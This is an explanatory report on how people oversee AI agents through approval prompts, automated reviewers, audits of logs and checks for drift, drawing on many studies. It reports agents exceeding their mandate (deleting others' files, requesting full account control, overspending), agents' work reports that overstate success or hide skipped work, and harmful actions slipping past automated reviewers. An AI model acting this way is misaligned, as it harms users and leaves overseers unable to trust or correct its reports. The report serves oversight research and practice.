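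The result may not carry over fully to a personal agent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files or money to lose, and a shell command is harder to read than a request to pay an airline. The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic sells the reviewer, so it has an interest in the outcome. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found poor approval decisions outside coding too, in everyday errands.

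### What a request is worth

An approval request interrupts the user, and it prevents harm only if the agent is about to make a mistake and the user notices. It is worth sending when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the interruption:

value of asking = (detection rate × chance of error × loss) − cost of interruption

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing the user $500, and asking for approval costs $1 in time and attention. The expected loss is $5, and the value of asking depends on how much of that loss the user would prevent. The table uses the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment.

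| Who answers | Detection rate | Expected loss prevented | Value after a $1 interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect checker | 100% | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| A tester early in a session | 17% | $0.85 | −$0.15 |
| The average tester | 13.6% | $0.68 | −$0.32 |
| A tester after 50 requests | 5% | $0.25 | −$0.75 |

The request is worthwhile only if the user would catch more than 20% of errors. To justify a request, the possible loss would have to exceed about $735 for the average tester and $2,000 for a tester after 50 requests.

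Unnecessary requests also make the necessary ones less valuable. If an action has a 1% chance of losing $1,000, asking a user who catches 17% of bad actions prevents $1.70 of expected loss, so the request is worth sending. If 50 trivial requests have lowered that rate to 5%, the same request prevents only $0.50 and isn't worth sending. Adding a harmless-looking prompt "just in case" can therefore make the user less safe.

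The loss in the formula is what the user can't get back. A hotel booking with free cancellation risks almost nothing if the user notices a mistake before the deadline, so checking it later makes more sense than approving it beforehand. Approving a non-refundable ticket beforehand makes more sense, because the user can't get the money back. The formula leaves out the harm from refusing actions that were fine. Including it would make frequent requests look even worse.

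The calculation supports saving requests for actions that could cause large, irreversible losses, and making each request easier to judge. It doesn't show that people should stop answering requests. The detection rates come from one experiment on code, and someone who gets one request a week, about a payment from their own account, probably does better than 17%, though nobody seems to have measured that.

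### Asking at better moments

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where in a long task an agent should stop to check with the user. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip or filling a shopping cart. Participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, searched from the beginning for the first bad step. They then told the agent how to fix that step and waited while it redid the rest.

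Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model of the time between one check and the next:

expected time = time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it, explain the correction and redo the work) + expected time for the remaining steps

Frequent checks add confirmation time, while rare checks let an early error spoil more of the later work. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time. It can use a different error rate for each step, so it can place more checks where the agent is less reliable.

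In the main experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's stops and once with a single check at the end. The stops cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Most of the gain came from tasks with early errors, where the stops cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

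Every pair of trials in that comparison contained an error, which favours checking along the way. The agents were also unreliable by design. Each of the shopping task's eight steps had an 87.5% chance of success in the model, so the agent would complete the whole task correctly only 34% of the time. An agent with a 99.5% chance of success at each step would do so 96% of the time, and most stops would interrupt the user unnecessarily.

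So with a reliable agent, the best lesson is probably to place a check near the start, where it can catch a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. Zhou and colleagues counted only lost time, and they suggest that high-stakes actions should have mandatory checks however accurate the agent is. For the Denver trip, the agent would ask about dates and budget at the start and check again before making the non-refundable payment.

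A persistent agent also has to consider what its user is doing when it asks for approval. A request at 3 a.m. either wakes the user or delays the task until morning. Saving the day's requests for the evening is less disruptive, but the user then has to answer them one after another, which is when Anthropic's testers did worst.

### Approving a plan

Plan approval replaces a series of small requests with a single plan. The agent describes what it intends to do, and the user approves, changes or rejects the plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

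This suggests that people read plans more closely, though the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Users may reject a safe plan because they have thought of something better, and a plan contains more to disagree with. Disagreement is still useful at this point because the agent hasn't done anything yet. A plan for the Denver trip might show that the agent means to book the hotel before checking the conference dates, which a request to open a hotel website wouldn't reveal.

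Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two ways of approving the work of an agent that operates a browser. In the older side panel, the agent lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. After the user clicks "Approve plan", the agent follows that plan and asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The newer panel has no such plan. In its manual mode, the agent asks before each action, and the user can allow everything on that website, allow the action once, or refuse. Anthropic has thus dropped the form of approval that its users engage with more in favor of one they mostly grant without much scrutiny, although the newer panel normally starts with automated review on.

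A plan can't settle everything in advance. The price of a flight may change after the user approves it, and a prompt injection may alter what the agent does later. A user who approved "send the auditor a report" wouldn't know from the plan that the report contained raw invoice rows.

### Showing what an action would complete

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for cases like the invoices. It quotes the user's original restriction and names the exact file, tool and recipient. Just above the buttons, one statement explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to judge whether it is one.

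The facts come from a separate recorder that tracks what the agent does, including which files it made from which others. Hossain and colleagues chose this because an agent that has gone wrong may also misreport its work.

In a test of the design, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The chronological log and the consequence screen contained the same facts.

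| Screen | What the user sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The tool's full inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The user's restriction and every event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | The same facts, with their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

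Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, and it is unclear whether arranging that information by consequence helps further. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the share of unsafe requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The two screens did equally badly when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each.

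Even with the ordinary prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differed, and so did the share of requests that were unsafe. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so it made sense for them to suspect every one, but no real user faces a share close to that.

The trade-off changes when unsafe requests are rare. If only ten in every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people refused at the same rates as in the study, replacing the ordinary prompt with the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and take almost five extra hours. The screen is not worth using for routine requests, but it may be for sending confidential files. Without such a screen, users can get part of the benefit by opening an attachment before approving the email.

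### How an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer removes most of these interruptions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes a design that first lets harmless actions through without review. These always include reading files and searching, as well as editing files inside the project folder, because the user can undo those edits. A separate model reviews shell commands, web requests and actions in connected services.

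This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or what the agent has read. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and leaving out the emails and web pages keeps strangers' instructions away from the reviewer. However, the reviewer often can't determine where something came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

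The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same evidence again, this time reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. If no user is available, as in some automated runs, it ends the work.

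OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex judges only actions that would reach outside a sandbox, an isolated area that software keeps separate from the rest of the computer. Codex can work freely inside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

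### What reviewers catch and what they miss

The 713 approvals show how much time an automated reviewer saves, but not how many of those decisions were right. The reviewer's 99% approval rate is higher than the 97% rate of Claude Code users approving by hand. To judge a reviewer, developers need to test it on actions they already know are harmful.

Anthropic's March tests included 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far while trying to help. The full reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. The quick first stage on its own missed 6.6%, so the reasoning that greatly reduced false alarms also let more harmful actions through. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of similar but synthetic cases. In deliberate tests, attackers have also got some harmful actions past both companies' reviewers.

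In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Approving one action also doesn't give permission for every similar action later. People misjudge each other's wishes too, but a colleague who is unsure can usually ask.

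Anthropic has since compared the two kinds of approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. The model found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. "Serious" meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

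This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing risky changes to live systems by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they can't be used to estimate how often either mode leads to harm.

Automated reviewers are good at catching actions that exceed a user's request when the request alone is enough to show the problem. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer compared the role with the request and stopped the action.

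### What a reviewer cannot know

Automated reviewers often approve actions the user didn't authorize. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of projects, without saying whose files. Under the benchmark, the agent should delete only the user's own, but it proposed deleting a colleague's as well, and the reviewer approved.

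Across 128 tasks of this sort, the three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope and blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate ones. They hardly distinguished between the two kinds of action, and Codex's reviewer blocked a slightly larger share of legitimate actions than of out-of-scope ones.

The reason was mostly missing information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its scope, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

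| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence helped the agents as well as the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed a forbidden action. Without the added sentence, using stronger models from the same companies as reviewers didn't reduce mistakes for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the product treats as a block.

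These results are close to a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the same rules they used to mark the answers, and a real user would leave something out. The results still explain how a reviewer can catch 89% of dangerous commands in one study and miss most forbidden actions in another. Anthropic's testers saw commands that would be dangerous for almost anyone, whereas deleting old files is ordinary and was wrong here only because of a wish the user hadn't expressed.

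Many of the mistakes a personal agent can make are hard for a reviewer to catch without knowing more about the user. A message telling a buyer that $100 less would be fine looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows that the seller has set a higher minimum price. An agent might also accept a dinner invitation from someone its user has been avoiding for a year, and nothing in the calendar would give a reviewer reason to object.

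*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that approval requests are easier to judge when permission is clear. Reviewers saw the same operation with different evidence of authority, such as a refund by someone whose power to issue refunds was still active or had ended. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly. They had all the evidence in writing, which is rare in a household.

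Adding a second reviewer is a poor substitute for that evidence. In a larger set of 1,215 access requests, the best single reviewer made one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Requiring a second model to agree prevented the wrong approval but blocked 171 more legitimate requests. Jing and colleagues warn that users who keep getting wrong refusals may turn off the protection or grant broader permissions.

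The user can also state limits in the request itself. If the trip album is shared, "Delete the blurry photos from the Denver trip" leaves the agent and the reviewer to guess whether to include other people's photos. "Delete only blurry photos that I took, and leave everyone else's" gives both a rule to apply. A limit in an old conversation or a separate instruction file may not reach the reviewer, so it is safer to repeat important limits when starting the task.

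### Automated review as the default

Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. On October 22, it announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would also use it by default starting the next week. This extends automated review beyond programmers to people who use Claude for email, documents and household tasks.

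The change gives some old settings a new meaning. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how each connected tool's setting combines with the user's chosen mode. The automated reviewer is on in "Auto" mode and off in "Skip" mode.

| Setting for the tool | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without review, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
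| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the reviewer flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

In "Auto" mode, an automated reviewer can approve actions set to "Needs approval" without asking the user. A person who chose that setting for email last summer, expecting to see each message, may now have an agent that sends messages after only an automated check. "Always allow" is now riskier relative to the alternatives because it usually skips the automated reviewer as well as the user. Someone who chose it months ago to avoid prompts can now switch to "Needs approval" and still avoid them while keeping the automated check.

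"Always ask" is the setting for actions the user wants to judge personally, and Anthropic was still rolling it out in late 2026. It covers only the chosen tool, so the agent may still get the same information through another one. Choosing "Always allow" in any later prompt overrides it. Anthropic says Claude "is built to ask", which is a weaker guarantee than a software block.

Anthropic advises people to stay close or return to manual approval for work that involves money, messages in the user's name or important files. But manually approving everything would bring back the large number of requests that made people inattentive. The Denver user would do better to leave searches and drafts to the reviewer, and set "Always ask" for the tools that send email or make payments. The user then gets a handful of requests, each about something only the user can judge, such as whether avoiding a 6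 a.m. flight is worth a $380 fare.

This works less well while the user is asleep. A scheduled task that reaches an "Always ask" tool may wait for an answer, or it may finish without using the tool. If the agent finds a cheap fare at 2 a.m., the user may wake up to find the ticket unbought and the price higher. Anthropic lets users approve a tool for all future runs of one scheduled task, which avoids the wait but turns the request back into a standing rule. For payments, it is probably safer to keep the approval request and miss an occasional cheap fare.

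## Checking what the agent has done

Even with well-designed approval requests, the Denver user will see only a few of the agent's actions in advance and can learn about the rest only by auditing them afterwards. An audit has four steps: choosing which actions to inspect, comparing them with the request, looking for evidence outside the agent's report, and recording the result. Someone checking an agent's emails and payments has no tests to run, unlike the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, and must find evidence elsewhere.

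### Choosing what to inspect

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a week and four of them are wrong. If the user checks 20 at random, the sample will include at least one wrong action about 35% of the time. The calculation starts with the chance that the sample misses all four. The first wrong action has 180 chances in 200 of being among those the user doesn't check. If it is, the second has 179 chances in 199, and so on:

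180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 = 0.654

The chance of including at least one is therefore 1 − 0.654, or 34.6%. Larger samples do better, but the work adds up quickly.

| Actions checked out of 200 | Chance of including at least one of the four errors |
|---|---|
| 20 | 35% |
| 40 | 59% |
| 60 | 76% |
| 105 | 95% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 20 actions is weak evidence that the rest are correct. Even if 26 of the 200 actions were wrong, the sample would include none of them about 5% of the time. Repeated checks are more likely to find errors. If the agent makes four errors every week, a user who checks 20 actions each week has an 82% chance of finding at least one within four weeks, and about 95% within seven.

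Sampling suits small errors that recur, but it is likely to miss a single wrong payment. A random sample of 20 out of 200 actions has only a 10% chance of including it. The user should therefore first read every action that is irreversible or that reached someone else, then sample the rest.

Suppose 15 of the 200 actions are of this kind, including one of the four errors. A user who reads all 15 is certain to come across that error. If the user also reads 20 of the other 185 actions, chosen at random, there is a 29% chance that they include at least one of the remaining three errors. If the user has time for only 20 checks in total, the random sample shrinks to five and the chance drops to 8%. Reading all 15 is usually still the better use of the time, because an email to the wrong client is more urgent than a misfiled receipt.

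The list of irreversible actions may be short. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that 1,148 of 355,942 actions by coding agents, or 0.3%, were commands that looked irreversible. The share will be higher for a personal agent because it sends messages and spends money, but the user can probably still read all of its irreversible actions.

The remaining actions are worth sampling because a small error can spread if nobody notices it. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. The error reached more than 170 apps.

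The user should draw the sample from a log that the software keeps, not from a list that the agent writes. For household purposes, the user can get a random enough sample by taking every tenth entry from a random starting point, rather than asking the agent to pick examples of its work.

### Comparing the work with the request

Users often don't recognise an error when they see one, which the arithmetic so far does not account for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants, who had been told that these checks covered only basic functionality, fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

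Participants did at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 did targeted checks produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. If the user in the earlier example recognises 40% of the wrong actions they inspect, the chance that a random sample of 20 exposes an error falls from 35% to 15%.

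One programming task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again might not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. To design a good check, a user starts from a specific requirement and works out what would look different if the agent had got it wrong.

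For the Denver trip, the user can use the mandate to check whether the hotel total is under $400 with taxes and fees, the dates cover the whole conference, the booking is refundable, and the walk to the venue takes less than 20 minutes. Checking only that a booking exists is weaker because almost any booking would pass.

Users' confidence is not a reliable sign that they have fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. After seeing their results for the first three tasks, they fixed 51% of these defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but they recognised more of the defects.

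People may also check less than they intend to. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 engineering students how they would use an AI on a future task like the one they had just seen. The students chose "use with verification" in 59% of 392 trials, but nobody observed whether they then verified anything.

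### Why the agent's report is weak evidence

When a task ends, the agent usually writes a summary of its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such summaries with software logs in 5,115 coding sessions and found that a summary mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and listing them all would make the summary too long. But the further an agent had strayed from its stated plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of what it had done.

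Summaries also contain claims that the records don't support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one such claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%). Some of these claims were false, and others went beyond the evidence. The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% of those overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had repaired a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

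Agents also skip parts of long jobs without mentioning it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if the agent read just one distinctive line of it, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file.

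These studies mostly cover programming and long document reviews, so the percentages may not apply to short errands. The files fit within what each model could read at once, so the agents could have finished the task. An agent that has to read two years of emails from an insurer could leave the same kind of gap.

Asking the agent whether it is sure adds little. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were complete, and the developer then hit an error caused by a missing database column. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) measured how often false progress passed an evaluation. On a task where anyone could check the result against a written specification, the rate was 50% when the agent judged its own work and zero when a separate model did. On a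 task where success was harder to see, the separate model's rate was 44%.

A second model is therefore useful mainly when it has something to check the report against. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed claims and false alarms, and 93 when it also had a guide to common kinds of misreporting. A user could give a separate chatbot the log and the summary, if they are happy to share both. This can expose a claim that the log contradicts, but it can't show that the bank refused a payment the agent submitted if the log doesn't record the refusal.

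### What would show that a bill was paid

When an agent reports "I paid the electricity bill", that sentence is model output and can be wrong in several ways. Each further piece of evidence rules out some of these errors.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | The agent reports a payment | It may never have tried to pay |
| An entry in the software's log | The agent submitted a payment | The website may have rejected it |
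| A confirmation from the electricity company | The company received the payment request | The payment may fail later |
| A completed payment in the bank's records | The money left the account | It may have gone to the wrong payee or customer number |
| The bill marked as paid in the company's account | The company applied the money to this bill | The agent may have broken a limit on the way |

The log mainly shows what the agent attempted, while outside records show the result. *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, includes a case in which an agent reported success although its final request was malformed and the website recorded no change. In such a case, a log entry reading "form submitted" could falsely reassure the user.

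Users need to open the outside record themselves. If they ask the agent to check the bank account, they just get another report from the agent. A confirmation email is better evidence when it comes from the company's own address and users read the original.

Outside records are also incomplete. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested assistants in a simulated world of shops, clinics and landlords. They graded each errand by reading the businesses' records and everyone's mailboxes first, then the agent's log. The records showed whether a booking existed, but only the log could show whether the agent had asked before paying. In some runs, an assistant without the company's added instructions and safeguards exceeded the user's budget and reported the excess afterwards.

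Wajo's assistant completed only 71% of the test errands, and OpenClaw completed 42%. The researchers made the errands difficult on purpose. They also work for Wajo, so its assistant's lead over the others needs independent confirmation. With completion rates like these, it is worth checking an agent's report that a task is done whenever the result matters.

The user can also start from outside records and look in the agent's log for each payment on the bank statement or each message in the sent folder. This can reveal actions missing from the log, which a check that starts from the log would not find.

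For most actions, this much checking would take more time than delegating the task saved. A user might rely on the log for a calendar change, look in the sent folder for an email, and check with both the bank and the company for a large bill. A late insurance premium is worth checking thoroughly because the user might otherwise discover the problem only when they make a claim.

### What software practitioners see and check

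*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives the best account of how people check agents at work. Besides the survey answers about approval requests, it includes interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and 115 practitioners' answers to general questions.

Practitioners learn about an agent mostly from the changes it makes and the records it leaves. In the survey, 74% reviewed its changes by hand, 67% looked at its logs or displayed reasoning, and 39% used another tool or agent to check the work. They knew much less about how the agent reached its decisions, which files it had opened, where their data went, or what any helper agents were doing. One interviewee understood only "observable things". Although 73% of survey respondents believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, nearly half of the interviewees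 described their understanding as partial or absent. About 63% of survey respondents sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

Seventy percent of respondents said they checked an agent's work more closely when it was risky or important, while 32% checked less closely once an agent had proved reliable. Time pressure could end checking almost entirely. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they tested whether the code worked and shipped it without reading any of it. Even people who valued seeing the agent's reasoning found it tiring to read, and 42% sometimes skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information.

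Checking less after a run of good work is reasonable if the agent keeps doing the same kind of task, but extending that trust to a new kind of task is risky. Checking less because of time pressure is harder to justify, since a deadline doesn't make the work more likely to be right. Users can expect to be busy some weeks, so it makes sense to decide in advance which checks they will never skip, such as reading the list of payments.

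These findings only partly apply to other users. The effects of familiarity, fatigue and deadlines probably apply to anyone, because they don't depend on knowing how to program. The amount of checking is probably specific to this group, because reading changes and logs is part of a programmer's job, and the volunteers were describing their own habits and may have overstated how much they check. Also, 59% of respondents would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, so many of them would refuse to use a personal agent in the way this work assumes.

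Skill matters too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. How often participants used agents made no detectable difference. Household users may have little practice reading logs but know their own errands well. They don't need technical training to see that the agent has booked a dentist appointment during a school play, as long as the display shows the booking prominently.

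### Whether better displays help

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) reports three studies of whether people find more errors when the display improves. The agent operated a web browser and left a trace, a step-by-step account with screenshots and explanations. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

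In the first study, participants ran several errands at once using the ordinary trace. One participant read that the agent had put three items in a food order and believed it, but the cart contained two. Another errand was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it guessed, and only three of those participants noticed.

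The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. When the answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

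For the third study, the researchers built a display organized around requirements and assumptions. A tick, question mark or cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half with this display and half with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
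|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the paper's averages. Correct judgments rose slightly because, with the new display, people accepted two right answers they had rejected with the ordinary trace. The display therefore seems to have made people faster and more confident without helping them find more errors. With 12 participants, even the gains in speed and confidence are uncertain.

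The ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that was wrongly recorded as met in the trace still got a tick. The ticks made the agent's report easier to read but no more accurate. A tick based on the shop's record of the order would have been much better evidence.

No 2026 study seems to have tested how people without technical training read a personal agent's log. The closest, *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026), tested how well 10 software developers and 10 people in jobs such as design and product management could identify why a coding agent had failed. From the raw trace, the developers identified the cause with 42% accuracy and the others with 18%. When they could also ask a chatbot to explain the trace, accuracy rose to 68% and 52%. With a diagram, a plain-language explanation and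 suggested fixes, it reached 89% and 76%.

These gains are consistent with the Microsoft result, because Joshi's participants already knew that the agent had failed and only had to work out why. A user auditing an agent has to notice the failure first. The study is also small, and some of its counts are inconsistent, with planning failures given as one of 32 in one place and 43.8% in another. Still, it suggests that a raw log is close to useless to an ordinary user, and that adding a chatbot's explanation is an easy improvement once the user knows something has gone wrong.

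### What a usable log shows

A log is most useful when each entry answers a question the user would ask during an audit. An entry for the Denver hotel might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hotel for the Denver conference | Whether the task called for this action |
| Data touched | Conference email, name, payment card | Whether the agent used more than it needed |
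| Recipient | The hotel's booking site | Who now has the data |
| Cost | $372, including tax | Whether it stayed under the $400 limit |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, free cancellation until 6 March | How long the user has to object |
| Skipped or failed | Two hotel sites did not load; walking time not checked | Which parts of the request remain open |

Agents' own summaries are most likely to leave out the last field. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to see what the agent had failed to find. In the Chalmers-led study, 58% of survey respondents wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity and 46% wanted to see what it had accessed.

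Cost reporting seems to be a particular weakness. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their experience with OpenClaw. They recorded whether each post described something the writer valued as supported or undermined. Of the 18 parts of the agent they compared, its accounting of the resources it used did worst, with only 35% of posts about it positive. People may post more when something annoys them, so the figure shows where complaints are concentrated rather than how many users are satisfied.

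The software should fill in as many fields as it can directly from the operations. It can record the recipient and the amount this way, but the model usually has to supply the purpose. A good display shows the user which fields were recorded from the operations and which are the agent's own account.

Grouping the entries also helps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends showing a finished unit of work as one set of changes, so people can judge related actions together. For the Denver trip, the user would see the hotel, flight and calendar entries side by side and could notice that the flight lands after the first session starts. Irreversible and outward-facing actions should still appear at the top, because users could miss them in a long group.

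After the audit, the user records what they checked, how they chose it, what evidence they used, what was wrong and what they changed. One line is enough: "First week of March: read all 15 messages and payments plus 20 other actions; one invitation went to an old address; corrected the contact." These notes are best kept where the agent can't edit them. They should include checks that found no errors, because the user needs to know how many actions they checked to compare one week with another. For example, two errors in 20 checked actions are much more worrying than two in 200.

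## Noticing and correcting drift

Suppose the Denver user's audit notes show about two errors a week in April and six a week by July. The agent is doing worse, but the count doesn't show why. The agent may have stored something untrue, its maker may have replaced the model, or the user may now want something different. In each case the agent has drifted, meaning that its behaviour has gradually moved away from its intended role or from what its user now wants. The user has to find the cause before choosing a correction, because deleting a memory won't fix a problem caused by a new model.

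### Failures that build up over time

Three of the 12 failure modes in the Carnegie Mellon study develop over repeated use: behavioural drift (56 of the 695 incidents), overextended authority (44) and unhealthy dependency (54). Wang and colleagues note that such failures are rarely visible in a single exchange.

In the drift incidents, an agent carried something from earlier exchanges into later ones. ChatGPT, for example, began addressing people by first names it had inferred from past conversations, even when they had switched memory off. Drift can also be quick, as when Microsoft's Tay chatbot picked up racist abuse from its users in 16 hours.

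In one case of overextended authority, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. The main remedy is to review permissions regularly.

Dependency is a change in the user. Most of these incidents involved people who had come to rely emotionally on a chatbot, but five involved highly autonomous systems. In one, a driver who had used Tesla's Autopilot for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes Autopilot was engaged on his fatal trip.

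Only 13 of the 56 drift incidents involved an agent that led the work, and the news doesn't cover gradual failures such as an agent slowly getting worse at choosing hotels.

### How customers talked a vending agent into zero prices

In November 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs set up a vending operation in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. A Claude agent called Claudius ordered the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, with instructions to make a profit. Joanna Stern's account for the Journal, republished by To Vima, covers the next three weeks.

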